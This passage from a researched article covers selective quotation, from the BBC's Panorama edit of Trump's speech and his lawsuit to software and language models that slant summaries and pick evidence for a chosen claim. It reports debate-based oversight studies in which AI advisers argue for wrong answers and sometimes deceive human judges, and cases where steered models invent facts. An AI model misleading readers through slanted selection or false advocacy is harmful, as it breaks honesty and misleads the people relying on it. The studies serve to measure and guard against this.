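The BBC has accepted that joining the excerpts changed the meaning. Its chair, Samir Shah, wrote to MPs on 10 November 2025 that the editing gave "the impression of a direct call for violent action", and he apologised for an "error of judgement" (*BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*). In a retraction published three days later, and quoted in Axios' *BBC formally apologizes to President Trump for documentary edit* (2025), the BBC admitted that it had made separate excerpts look like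 one continuous section of the speech, but said this was unintentional.

The BBC also has a case that the edit was true to the speech as a whole. According to its court filing, more than 100 people charged over the attack told courts that they had understood Trump's remarks as a call to action, but many of them were asking for bail or a lighter sentence and had a reason to shift the blame. In 2022 a US judge found it plausible that the speech had incited supporters to imminent violence, as the media law blog Inforrm (2025) noted. Trump also told the crowd again, after the words about fighting, that they were going to walk to the Capitol.

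That evidence is relevant to what the speech meant to its audience, but the 12 seconds are still not an accurate record of what Trump said. A viewer could have judged the speech's effect reasonably and still wrongly believed that Trump had linked the march and the fighting in a single statement. A visible break between the clips would have reduced that risk, although the viewer would still not have heard the word "peacefully".

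The New World's fiercely critical article *Michael Prescott himself doctored Trump quote in his anti-BBC report* pointed out a similar fault in Prescott's own quotation. Prescott presented it as what Trump "actually said", but joined the phrases without an ellipsis to mark the gaps. The phrases came from one short passage, so he cut much less than the BBC did. But he left out the lines about weakness and strength, so his readers would have imagined a milder speech than the one Trump gave.

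### What the BBC knew, and who resigned

The BBC's standards committee discussed the edit in January and May 2025. According to Shah, BBC News told the committee that the edit was meant to convey the speech's message, so that viewers could understand how Trump's supporters had received it. Some members were concerned, but the committee did not pursue the matter, partly because the programme had drawn little audience feedback. Shah wrote that more formal action would have been better.

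If the explanation is accurate, the editors chose words to support a view they already held of the speech, which is selective extraction even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. The BBC's *Newsnight* had broadcast a similarly edited clip in 2022, according to a report carried by the Daily Sun. This might mean that some BBC journalists regarded such joins as ordinary shortening, though it doesn't prove what the *Panorama* team was thinking.

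The lack of complaints suggests that a smooth join is hard to notice. In early November 2025 the *Daily Telegraph* published Prescott's memo, and more than 500 complaints followed. On 9 November the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. The edit was one of several issues in the memo, which also criticised coverage of immigration, transgender issues and the war in Gaza, DW reported. A board member, Shumeet Banerji, resigned later that month.

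Prescott gave evidence to MPs on 24 November, recorded in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025). He denied any political motive and said he did not consider the BBC institutionally biased. Roberts reported in *Donald Trump's reputation 'probably' not tarnished by Panorama edit, UK MPs told* that Prescott also told them the edit had "probably not" damaged Trump's reputation.

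### The lawsuit

Trump sued the BBC in a federal court in Florida on 15 December 2025. He demanded $5 billion for defamation and another $5 billion under a state law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

Genuine words can support a defamation claim in the US if their arrangement or an omission creates a false impression. But a public official must also prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Disliking the person is not enough. In its motion to dismiss Trump's lawsuit, the BBC argued that he also had to show that the BBC either intended the false impression or knew of it and was reckless about it. As evidence against malice, the BBC cited its stated purpose, its prompt retraction and the rest of the hour-long film. It also argued that it had not shown the programme in the US, and that Trump could not have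 suffered much harm because he won the election eight days after the broadcast.

On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed the trade-practices claim but allowed the defamation claim to proceed (ABC News, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). Kuntz rejected the argument that the BBC had merely condensed a long speech, describing the edit as "creating something different than what was stated in the speech". In a passage Sanders quotes, he reasoned that the long gap between the statements made it plausible that the BBC knew, or should have known, that the result could not be truthful.

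The ruling means Trump's allegation of malice is plausible enough to go forward, but Kuntz has not decided whether it is true. The BBC says it remains confident in its position. Trump must answer questions from its lawyers under oath by 22 January 2027. Sanders gives 3 May 2027 as the trial date, while EconoTimes' *Trump's BBC Defamation Case Gets a New Deposition Deadline* (2026) describes it as the deadline for both sides to be ready for trial.

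## How does software pick out the text that supports a chosen claim?

To find text that supports a claim, a program needs a rule for scoring text, so that it can keep only the highest-scoring parts. The rule can be very simple. CX_DB8, the debaters' tool, scores each word by how close it is in meaning to the claim, while a program from 2018 removes every sentence with the wrong tone. Both now look dated next to language models, but many search tools still rely on the kind of comparison that CX_DB8 makes.

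### Scoring words by their closeness to a claim

CX_DB8 represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Software learns these vectors from large collections of text, such as Wikipedia, by recording which words appear near which others. Words that turn up in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Roush describes a process with five steps:

1. The user types a claim, which Roush calls the "bias query". A single word or a whole document also works.
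2. The program finds the vector for each word in the claim and averages them, so that one vector represents the whole claim.
3. For each word in the document, the program takes a window of neighbouring words and averages their vectors in the same way. The window shrinks at the edges of the document. With a window of six words, for example, the first word's window contains only three.
4. The program calculates how similar each window is to the claim, and gives that score to the word.
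5. The user chooses what percentage of the document to underline and what percentage to highlight, and the program marks the words with the highest scores.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The program calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying the first numbers of the two vectors together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

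Real word vectors often contain 300 numbers, but this example uses two. The first measures how much a word relates to looks, and the second how much it relates to whether parts work. The claim is "broken lid". If "broken" is (0, 4) and "lid" is (2, 2), the claim's average is (1, 3). The document is "beautiful kettle, cracked hinge", and each window covers a word and its immediate neighbours.

| Word | Its own vector | Average of its window | Similarity to "broken lid" | Similarity to "working lid" |
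|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| kettle | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| cracked | (0, 4) | (1.33, 2.67) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| hinge | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For "cracked", the score is (1 × 1.33 + 3 × 2.67) / (3.16 × 2.98), or 0.99. A user who asks for the top half of the document gets "cracked hinge". Without windows, "kettle" and "hinge" would tie at 0.89 because they have the same vector. With windows, "hinge" scores higher because its only neighbour is "cracked", whereas "kettle" is also next to "beautiful".

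Roush tried windows of 6, 12 and 20 words on a passage about economic decline and war. Longer windows produced longer unbroken runs of text, because adjacent words then share most of their neighbours and get similar scores. Roush accepted that choosing individual words makes for worse grammar than choosing sentences, and pointed out that it also makes it easier to piece together a biased summary with "a meaning that was not intended" by the author.

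The claim in that test was "Economic decline causes unending war". The passage says only that periods of economic decline "may increase the likelihood of external conflict". The similarity score does not reflect the difference between those two statements. Words about decline and conflict score well whether the author asserts a link, doubts it or reviews what others have written about it.

CX_DB8 can also produce an ordinary summary. If the user types "-1" instead of a claim, the program runs the same calculation it uses for a slanted summary, but with the document itself as the query. It keeps the words closest to the document's overall average.

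According to Roush, most debaters liked the tool's speed, but some worried that it would discourage competitors from reading the research they cite. Roush thought it would be most useful for documents that debaters find just before a speech. That is also when they have the least time to check what the program left out.

### Why opposite claims get similar scores

The ice cream problem that Roush conceded follows from the way software learns word vectors. People use "love" and "hate" in the same kinds of sentences, so the two words get similar vectors. Averaging them with the vectors for "I", "ice" and "cream" brings "I love ice cream" and "I hate ice cream" even closer together. A search for criticism of ice cream may therefore return a good deal of praise for it.

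The last column of the table shows the same result for the claim "working lid". Reviewers use "working" and "broken" about the same parts, so "working" might have the vector (0.4, 3.6), close to that of "broken". The average vector for "working lid" is then (1.2, 2.8), and the program again picks "cracked hinge", this time as support for the claim that the lid works.

Newer software uses a neural network to turn a whole sentence into one vector, which takes word order into account, but it has a similar weakness. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", first using a strong sentence model called MPNet and then a version they had retrained to notice negation.

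| What the sentence says | MPNet | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence is too thin to call it real | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is undoubtedly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

A search with the original MPNet would rank the hoax sentence as better support than the sentence that agrees with the claim. Similarity scores can also miss a negation in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about a grant programme that says additional funding may be available. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the opposite statement scored as closer to the original than the harmless rewording did.

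To retrain MPNet, Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. The training pushed each sentence's vector away from those of its negated versions and pulled it towards those of its hedged ones. They then tested the model on NevIR, where each item has two nearly identical passages that differ in a negation, and two questions, each suited to one passage. A model passes an item only if it matches both questions correctly, which guessing would do 25% of the time. The original MPNet passed 8% of the items and the retrained version 41%. A score can fall below chance because a model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same passage higher for both questions.

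The retraining that brought this improvement also lowered the model's score on general search tasks from 43 to 36. The model's results may still make a claim look better supported than it is, because the training treated "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school". A search for a claim stated with certainty could therefore return a hedged one.

Another remedy is to retrain sentence models on arguments for and against controversial claims, as Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) did in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*. The original models grouped texts well by topic but struggled to separate opposing views on the same topic. The retrained model was better at sorting opinions.

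### Throwing out sentences with the wrong tone

A program can also slant an extract by tone, which is cruder because the program doesn't need to be given the claim. In *Tone Biased MMR Text Summarization*, Chaudhari and Mattukoyya (2018) added one step to a standard summarising program, and they called their method naïve.

The standard program begins by giving each word in each sentence a weight, known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

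w = tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the sentence, N is the total number of sentences, and df is the number of sentences that contain the word. Rarer words therefore get more weight. Two of the sample review's seven sentences contain "lid" and one contains "handle". With natural logarithms, "lid" has a weight of log(7/2), or 1.25, in each sentence that contains it, and "handle" has a weight of log(7/1), or 1.95.

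The program then makes a query from the most frequent words in the documents and ranks the sentences by their cosine similarity to it. So far nothing favours one side, because the query comes from the documents themselves.

Next the program removes repetition by means of a formula called maximal marginal relevance (MMR):

MMR(S) = λ × Sim₁(S, Q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim₂(S, S′)

Sim₁ measures how relevant the sentence S is to the query Q. Sim₂ measures how much S resembles the sentences on a shortlist, S′, and the formula uses the closest resemblance as a penalty. If λ is 0.7, a sentence with a relevance of 0.6 and a resemblance of 0.5 scores 0.42 − 0.15, or 0.27. Another with a relevance of 0.5 and a resemblance of 0.1 scores 0.35 − 0.03, or 0.32. The second sentence scores higher, although it is less relevant, because it overlaps less with the shortlist.

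Setting λ to 1 would remove the penalty, and setting it to 0 would leave only the penalty. Chaudhari and Mattukoyya mistakenly explain 1 as giving the most diversity, but the formula is clear. They got their best results with λ between 0.5 and 0.7.

The added step comes between the ranking and the removal of repetition. A free software library called TextBlob rates the words in each sentence as positive or negative and combines the ratings. The program discards sentences with a negative total and keeps neutral and positive ones for the shortlist. To produce a critical summary, the user has it discard the positive sentences.

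The seven sentences of the sample review had invented sentiment scores in an earlier example. On a scale from −1 to 1, those become 0, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.4. The filter removes the cracked hinge, the hot handle and the final verdict, which leaves:

> I bought this kettle in March. It boils a litre in two minutes and looks beautiful. For the first month I would have recommended it to anyone. The new lid has worked perfectly since.

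This reads as praise, but a careful shopper might wonder what happened to the old lid, or why the recommendation lasted only a month. The filter also removed some praise, because "good value" was in the same sentence as the warning about the reviewer's parents. Reversing the filter would keep that whole sentence, so the critical version would call the kettle good value. A program that picks individual words, as CX_DB8 does, could separate the praise from the warning.

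Chaudhari and Mattukoyya tested their program on clusters of news articles that came with summaries written by people. Some of the human summaries were negative overall, but the program's summaries were positive for every cluster. When the articles were mostly negative, the program had to drop many sentences, and the researchers acknowledged that information was lost. They suggested that future programs could reword negative sentences instead of deleting them.

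The summaries' positive total was almost guaranteed, because an extract that contains only sentences scoring zero or more cannot average below zero on the same scale. Nobody asked readers whether the summaries seemed positive. Word ratings can also be wrong for the subject. "Hot" might be praise for soup but a complaint about a handle. Chaudhari and Mattukoyya said that users would have to define positive and negative for their own material. They had in mind uses such as showing prospective buyers the positive version of product reviews.

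### Learning from debaters' cards

A programmer can show software many examples of people choosing text to support a claim, instead of writing a rule. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) collects 187,386 documents, each with a claim and the words a debater underlined to support it. They come from seven years of material that students and coaches prepared at summer debate camps and then published. The documents average 520 words, the underlined extracts 198 and the claims 14.

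*DebateKG* (Roush and Mezzetti, 2023) added another 53,180 documents. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger collection of about 3.5 million documents, including cards from the regular competitive season. But debaters often reuse each other's cards, and removing incomplete entries and near-duplicates left 692,989 documents.

Each card in OpenDebateEvidence is a set of progressively shorter summaries. Underlining marks the text that matters to the argument, and highlighting marks the smaller part that the debater reads aloud. The claim, or "tag", appears at the top in the debater's own words. Roush and Mezzetti explain that in a speech, the debater reads the tag slowly, gives the citation, and then reads the highlighted words very fast. A typical speech includes 3 to 12 cards.

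These collections are unusual because the bias is part of the data. Debaters often write the tag first and then look for evidence to fit it. In the documentation for OpenDebateEvidence, Roush and colleagues say almost all the evidence is truthful, but a lot of important information may be missing if it did not help the argument. They also mention debaters inserting words that were not in the source, though they believe such problems affect no more than 200 cards.

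The averages understate how much debaters leave out. A card quotes only part of its source, such as a few pages of a report, so the debater has already left text out before underlining anything. Software trained on cards can learn which 198 of 520 words a debater kept, but it has no information about the rest of the report.

Roush and Balaji trained three language models of the time to predict whether a debater had underlined each word. They tested the models on 18,738 documents and scored them with ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. On the simplest version of ROUGE, Longformer scored 60 out of 100, BERT 56 and GPT-2 52. Longformer probably did best because it can process more text at once. All three matched the debaters' underlining more closely than CX_DB8 did. A high score means only that a model's extract resembles the debater's, even if the debater was unfair to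 the source.

These models also received only the document, not the claim, so they could learn what debaters tend to underline in general but could not select text to support a particular conclusion. Some documents contain arguments for both sides, as Roush and Balaji noted, and a debater wants only the portions that help. They wrote that a program able to make an extract for a particular argument would be extremely useful to debaters. CX_DB8 could do that, but it could not learn from the cards how to do it well.

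Matching by similarity also caused problems for whole arguments. Roush and Mezzetti built a program that links cards into a case. The user supplies the first and last claims, and the program finds a chain between them in which each claim is close in meaning to the next. One chain, from the claim that humans cause global warming to the claim that air pollution causes extinction, included "Warming prevents drought and famine" followed by "Warming leads to marine life extinction". These two claims are close in meaning because both are about the effects of warming, but a debater who read both would be arguing against their own case.

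### What language models changed

A language model can read a claim and a passage together instead of reducing each to a single vector before comparing them, which helps with words like "not". *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports how many kinds of search software did on the NevIR negation test. Most of the older systems had done no better than chance. Language models given the passages to rank, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, improved on earlier approaches by 20%. They still did worse than people, but those models are now nearly two years old, and current ones probably do better.

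Language models can also judge which side a text supports. Roush and colleagues asked models to decide whether the affirmative or the negative team had used a card from OpenDebateEvidence. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was right 79.5% of the time without special training and 87.1% after training on a million examples. This is a rough test of stance, because a model might answer correctly by recognising the kinds of argument each side usually makes.

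*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a later system that prepares and delivers both sides of a full debate. Its search tool is simpler than the one in CX_DB8 and only matches keywords in a collection of more than 3 million cards. However, copies of a language model write the search queries, read the cards that come back, and choose the best evidence for the argument they are building. Another copy reviews the result and can send it back for another round. DeepDebater often goes through hundreds of cards for one argument.

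Five experienced debate coaches compared three of DeepDebater's arguments with three written by people, without knowing which were which. They rated how accurately the tags summarised the cards on a scale from 1 to 5, giving DeepDebater 4.81 and the human debaters 4.05. The sample is small, but the result suggests that software can now match claims to supporting text at least as well as competitors do. The rating does not measure whether a card was fair to its original source, and debaters had already cut every card in the collection to support an argument.

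Most users don't need a system like DeepDebater, because they can tell a language model what they want. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested how well this works for the sentiment of summaries. Their basic prompt asked for a three-sentence summary of an article. For a positive version they added "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints", and for a negative one they asked the model to emphasise negative consequences, criticisms and concerns.

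They compared these prompts with a method called steering, which changes the model's internal calculations. To make a steering vector for sentiment, they gave the model 100 pairs of sentences, each with a positive and a negative sentence on the same topic. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, at one layer of the network. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets:

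steering vector = average of (positive activations − negative activations)

While the model writes a summary, the program multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at the same layer. A negative strength tends to make the summary gloomier. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, so it works with openly available models but not through an ordinary chat window.

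The table gives the average sentiment of news summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Towards negative | Neutral | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | −0.30 | | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −0.55 | | 0.79 |

A one-sentence prompt was therefore about as effective as moderate steering, even in a model this small. Larger models responded more strongly to both methods, which worked about equally well on them. Combining the two had a stronger effect than either alone. With Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model from Google, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction. Steering alone had the same effect only at three times that strength.

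Llama 3.1 8B wrote neutral, positive and negative summaries of an article about a giant burger that a French restaurateur had named after the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. The neutral summary gave both the price and the ingredients. The positive one listed the beef, bacon and three types of cheese but left out the price, and said the burger would remain "a culinary icon". The negative one did not list the ingredients, called the price outrageous and described the burger as "a cynical attempt" to profit from Ibrahimović's fame. A tool that only copies words from the article could have made the same omissions, but it could have included those opinions only if they were in the article.

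Strong steering also made the models invent facts. Braun and colleagues had people check 25 summaries at each setting for statements that contradicted the article. Llama 3.2 1B produced 4 contradictions without steering, 10 when steered towards negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5, and 9 when steered towards positive. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 1, 3 and 4. Prompts had very little effect on writing quality. Asking for a positive or negative summary slightly reduced its similarity to neutral human-written summaries, which Braun and colleagues attributed to the stronger focus on one side of the article.

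## Can any document be made to say anything?

Roush claimed only that readers can sometimes get the summary they want out of a document. The stronger claim that a selective reader can get any message out of any document is nearly true if the reader may pick out single letters, but false if the reader has to keep whole words or sentences. Even then, the reader has plenty of room to mislead.

### How many extracts a document contains

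The number of ways to choose k items from n, keeping them in their original order, is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The documents that Roush and Balaji collected from debaters average 520 words, of which the debaters underlined 198. The table shows how many extracts of about that length a 520-word document contains, assuming that it has 25 sentences.

| What the selector keeps | Calculation | Possible extracts |
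|---|---|---|
| Any 198 of the 520 words | C(520, 198) = 520! / (198! × 322!) | About 4 × 10¹⁴⁸ |
| 198 words in ten unbroken stretches | C(197, 9) × C(323, 10) | About 3 × 10³³ |
| Ten of the 25 sentences | C(25, 10) = 25! / (10! × 15!) | 3,268,760 |

In the middle row, the first term counts the ways to divide 198 words into ten stretches, and the second counts the ways to place those stretches among the 322 dropped words.

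Almost all of the 10¹⁴⁸ extracts are gibberish. A random choice of 198 words would form about 123 separate fragments, averaging 1.6 words each. Keeping every third word of the sample review gives an extract that begins "this March a two looks the". This is why the number of possible extracts falls so steeply when the words have to come in ten stretches, as they might in a readable card.

Many of the extracts are also nearly identical. Swapping one of the 198 kept words for one of the 322 dropped words can turn any extract into 63,756 others, and most of those swaps would not give a reader a new message. Choosing words also cannot add a subject that the author never mentioned. The sample review has 76 words, so it has about 8 × 10²² possible extracts, but none of them mentions the kettle's noise or its guarantee.

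### Messages made from letters

Selecting individual letters allows much more freedom than selecting whole words, because the letters can spell words that the author never used. For example, deleting five letters from the sample review's "It boils a litre" leaves "It is a lie".

So-called Bible codes also come from selecting letters, but they follow a rule that makes the results look less arbitrary. The searcher removes all spaces and punctuation, picks a starting letter, and then reads letters at a fixed distance from each other. McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, define such a sequence of k letters as

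g(n), g(n + d), g(n + 2d), …, g(n + (k − 1)d)

where n is the position of the first letter and d is the distance between letters. A negative d means reading backwards. As an English example, they show the words "mail" and "bombs" close together in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber".

In the Hebrew text of Genesis, a reader who starts at the first T and moves forward 50 letters at a time will find the word "Torah". Genesis has 78,064 letters, so a four-letter word has about two billion possible positions if the starting letter and spacing can vary. Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay report in *The Torah Codes* that "Torah" appears in 56,769 of them.

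Michael Drosnin's bestseller *The Bible Code* (1997) presented similar sequences as predictions. In one example, the name of Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister assassinated in 1995, crosses a phrase that Drosnin translated as "an assassin who will assassinate". Each letter of Rabin's name is almost 5,000 letters from the next. Drosnin told *Newsweek* that he would believe his critics when they found a message about a prime minister's assassination "encrypted in Moby Dick".

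The mathematician Brendan McKay took up the challenge in *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!* (1997). He published letter patterns from Herman Melville's novel about the deaths of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, Leon Trotsky, Martin Luther King, John F. Kennedy and Rabin. Bar-Hillel and colleagues mention that he also published one about Drosnin. He found these patterns although English is less flexible than Hebrew, which leaves out most vowels. McKay attributed them all to chance and explained that they look amazing because people underestimate how many things there are to look for and how many places there are to look.

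Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg made a more careful case in the journal *Statistical Science* in 1994. They accepted that any long text contains such patterns, but argued that Genesis has more than chance would produce. They paired the names of 32 famous rabbis with their dates of birth or death, and found that the names appeared unusually close to the matching dates in the text. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 60,000.

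McKay and colleagues replied that the list of names had left a lot of room for choice. The rabbis had many nicknames, titles and spellings, and the list included only some of them. McKay and colleagues got an equally strong result from a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* by choosing differently from the same kinds of names. The original result also depended heavily on a few entries. Without the four rabbis who contributed most to it, the probability rose from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

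### An experiment with right and wrong answers

Someone who must quote whole sentences can use only the sentences the author wrote. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested how far such a person could still mislead a reader, using two sets of reading-comprehension exams for Chinese students of English. RACE has articles and stories with four possible answers to each question, and DREAM has dialogues with three. Teachers wrote the wrong answers in both sets to look plausible.

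Perez and colleagues first trained a program, the judge, to answer the questions. They then gave each of several other programs, called agents, one answer to support, right or wrong. Each agent looked for sentences in the passage that would make the judge most confident in that answer if the judge saw nothing else, and it could not change their wording.

An agent picks its sentences one at a time by this rule:

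next sentence = argmax over s of p(answer | E ∪ {s}, question, options)

Here E is the set of sentences the agent has already picked, which starts empty, s is a candidate sentence, and p is the judge's probability for the assigned answer. "Argmax" picks the candidate that makes p largest.

Suppose the question is whether a shopper should buy the kettle in the sample review, and the agent has to support "no". The judge might give "no" a probability of 0.70 after reading only the sentence about the hot handle, 0.65 after the one about the cracked hinge, and less after any other. The agent picks the handle sentence. It then tries pairing that sentence with each remaining one, and adds the hinge sentence if that pair scores highest, perhaps at 0.85.

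Programmers call such a rule greedy, because it takes the best next step and never goes back. Choosing ten of 25 sentences this way takes 25 + 24 + … + 16, or 205, trials instead of the 3,268,760 needed to test every combination. But a greedy agent can miss sentences that help its case only when combined with others. "For the first month I would have recommended it to anyone" sounds like praise, so an agent supporting "no" would not start with it, even though it makes the cracked hinge sound worse when the two appear together.

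Some agents tried every sentence on the judge, as in this example. Others learned to predict the judge's response. Perez and colleagues then replaced the judge with people recruited online. Each person saw a question, the possible answers and a single sentence that an agent had picked, but not the passage. The test used 100 questions from each set of exams, and five people responded to each combination of question and assigned answer. For comparison, three people also picked the sentence they thought best supported each answer.

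The table shows how often people chose the assigned answer on the RACE questions.

| Sentence shown | Any assigned answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Best agent's choice | 42.0% | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Human selectors' choice | 41.6% | 75.1% | 30.4% |

One genuine sentence therefore roughly doubled the share of people who chose a given wrong answer. Still, more than two-thirds of people did not choose it, and they chose right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. The best agent, which had learned to predict the judge's reactions, did about as well as the human selectors. Cruder agents that only compared weighted word counts got people to choose the assigned answer 33.5% and 38.0% of the time.

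### How much of the advantage came from the truth

People who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time, about twice as often as they would have by guessing at random, because the wording of the options often reveals it. For example, one question asks which statement about deserts is not true, and one of the options is "There aren't any living things in the deserts."

On RACE, selection helped wrong answers nearly as much as right ones when measured by odds, which allow a fairer comparison between answers with different starting points. The odds are the share of people who chose an answer divided by the share who did not. The best agent's sentence multiplied the odds for right answers by 2.7, from 1.11 to 2.94, and the odds for wrong answers by 2.4, from 0.19 to 0.45.

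Right answers had a clearer advantage on DREAM. The best agent there raised the share choosing a right answer from 43.3% to 79.4%, which multiplied the odds by about 5. It raised the share choosing a wrong answer from 28.4% to 38.7%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.6. The DREAM passages had about 12 sentences, compared with 18 in RACE, so the agents may have had less material to support a wrong answer.

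One RACE passage shows how a text can appear to support a wrong answer. It says that carelessness causes many big fires, but also mentions lighted cigarettes, dry grass and hay that catches fire by itself. The question asks what causes many big fires, and each of those four causes is a possible answer. People who saw one agent's sentence chose the answer that agent was supporting, while people who saw all four agents' sentences correctly chose carelessness.

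The same thing happened more generally when people saw the sentences for every answer together. After reading about three sentences chosen by the best agents, they answered 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% after reading the whole passage.

### Limits of the experiment

The test with people used only one sentence per answer. An answer with several sentences might make a more convincing case, or might include a fact that undermines the case.

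The software was also weak by current standards. The judge that guided the best agent answered only 65% of RACE questions correctly even with the full passage, and some agents exploited its quirks. In a passage about Yueyang Tower, once called South Tower, agents convinced a judge of two wrong names by selecting sentences that supported neither. A better judge might lead an agent to better sentences. But the human selectors understood the passages and did no better than the best agent, so the passages may have limited how well any selector could do.

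Teachers had designed the exams' wrong answers to tempt students, often with details from the passage, so these answers were easier to support than most false claims would be. Perez and colleagues had first tried SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in the passage, and there the agents learned to convince the judge only when they supported the correct answer. That result is strong evidence that not every document can support every claim, at least when the selector has to keep whole sentences.

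### Later tests with language models

No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with current language models. Two later studies used a similar set-up, in which an adviser could quote from a story that the judge could not read. The adviser could also argue in its own words, so the results do not isolate the effect of selection.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a judge questioned a single adviser about a science-fiction story and then chose between two answers. The adviser had to support one answer, which was wrong half the time. Software highlighted exact quotations so the judge could trust them. When human advisers supported the wrong answer, they persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Judges who guessed would have been wrong 50% of the time, so a dishonest adviser's evidence still helped them slightly on average.

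The human advisers, most of them student debaters, revealed about 6% of the story. In 52% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. OpenAI's GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving people and succeeded 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues thought its training to be helpful and honest might partly explain this.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and software picked the most persuasive. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without an adviser and 78% with one, although half of the advisers supported a wrong answer. Of the mistakes people made with an adviser, 74% involved a failure to draw out key evidence.

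Khan and colleagues also tested quotations without commentary, this time with a language model as the judge. The judge was more accurate when advisers could only quote the story than when they could also argue. It did worst when advisers could argue but not quote, because they could then lie more easily. So the story's exact words tended to favour the right answer more than the advisers' arguments did. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) similarly found that people did better with snippets of the text, while arguments for each side had no clear effect.

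In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a right or wrong statement about a little-known technology. Claude had no hidden text to quote. People were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 49% afterwards. The lack of verified quotations may be one reason they did not improve as people in the 2024 study did, but the questions and advisers were also different.

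### What gives a selector more room

Selecting smaller pieces of a text makes more claims possible. The seven sentences of the sample review can form 127 extracts, and none contains the claim that the reviewer would buy the kettle for their parents. A selector who can drop single words can create that claim by removing the "not", and one who can pick out single letters can spell claims that don't depend on what the author meant.

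A longer source offers more to choose from, provided that its contents are mixed. Suppose that one sentence in a hundred could pass as support for some claim. If those sentences are scattered at random, the chance that a text of N sentences contains at least one is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

That is 22% for 25 sentences and more than 99% for 500. The calculation suits a large collection of reviews by different people, but not a consistent document. A manual that never mentions the price gives no support to a claim about the price, however long it is. Michael and colleagues expected judges to find the truth less easily when a question draws on more evidence.

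Selection also works better when the reader cannot see what was left out. For example, the true but irrelevant passages that Wang and colleagues gave to language models misled the models in only 0.9% of cases when they also had the correct passage. Careful reading offers less protection. When asked directly whether such a passage applied to the question, the models correctly answered that it did not in only 62.4% of cases, although the passage stated the person, time or place it was about. Even on the questions where they identified the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time if they had no other passage.

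A suspicious reader can ask for the missing evidence, as the judges did in the experiments with advisers. But Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who gets none cannot easily tell whether the adviser is hiding it or it doesn't exist.

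## Do AI summaries lean towards what the reader asks for?

A reader can influence an AI summary in at least three ways. Someone who wants to put the sample review on a sales page might ask for a slant directly, as in "Summarise this review and stress the positives". They might only state their role, as in "I sell kettles. Summarise this review", or ask a question that implies an answer, such as "Why is this kettle a good buy?" A model can also change a source's tone without being asked, which can affect what people buy.

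Models readily slant summaries when told to. The effects of roles and question wording are less certain, because they look large or small depending on how researchers measure them.

### Ordering a slant

Braun and colleagues showed that one sentence in a prompt can make a news summary more positive or more negative. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, ran a similar test with politics. They used 1,000 news articles, split equally between those labelled left, centre and right by AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of the news media. Nine models summarised every article in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) under each of four instructions: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read each summary without the article and labelled it left, centre or right.

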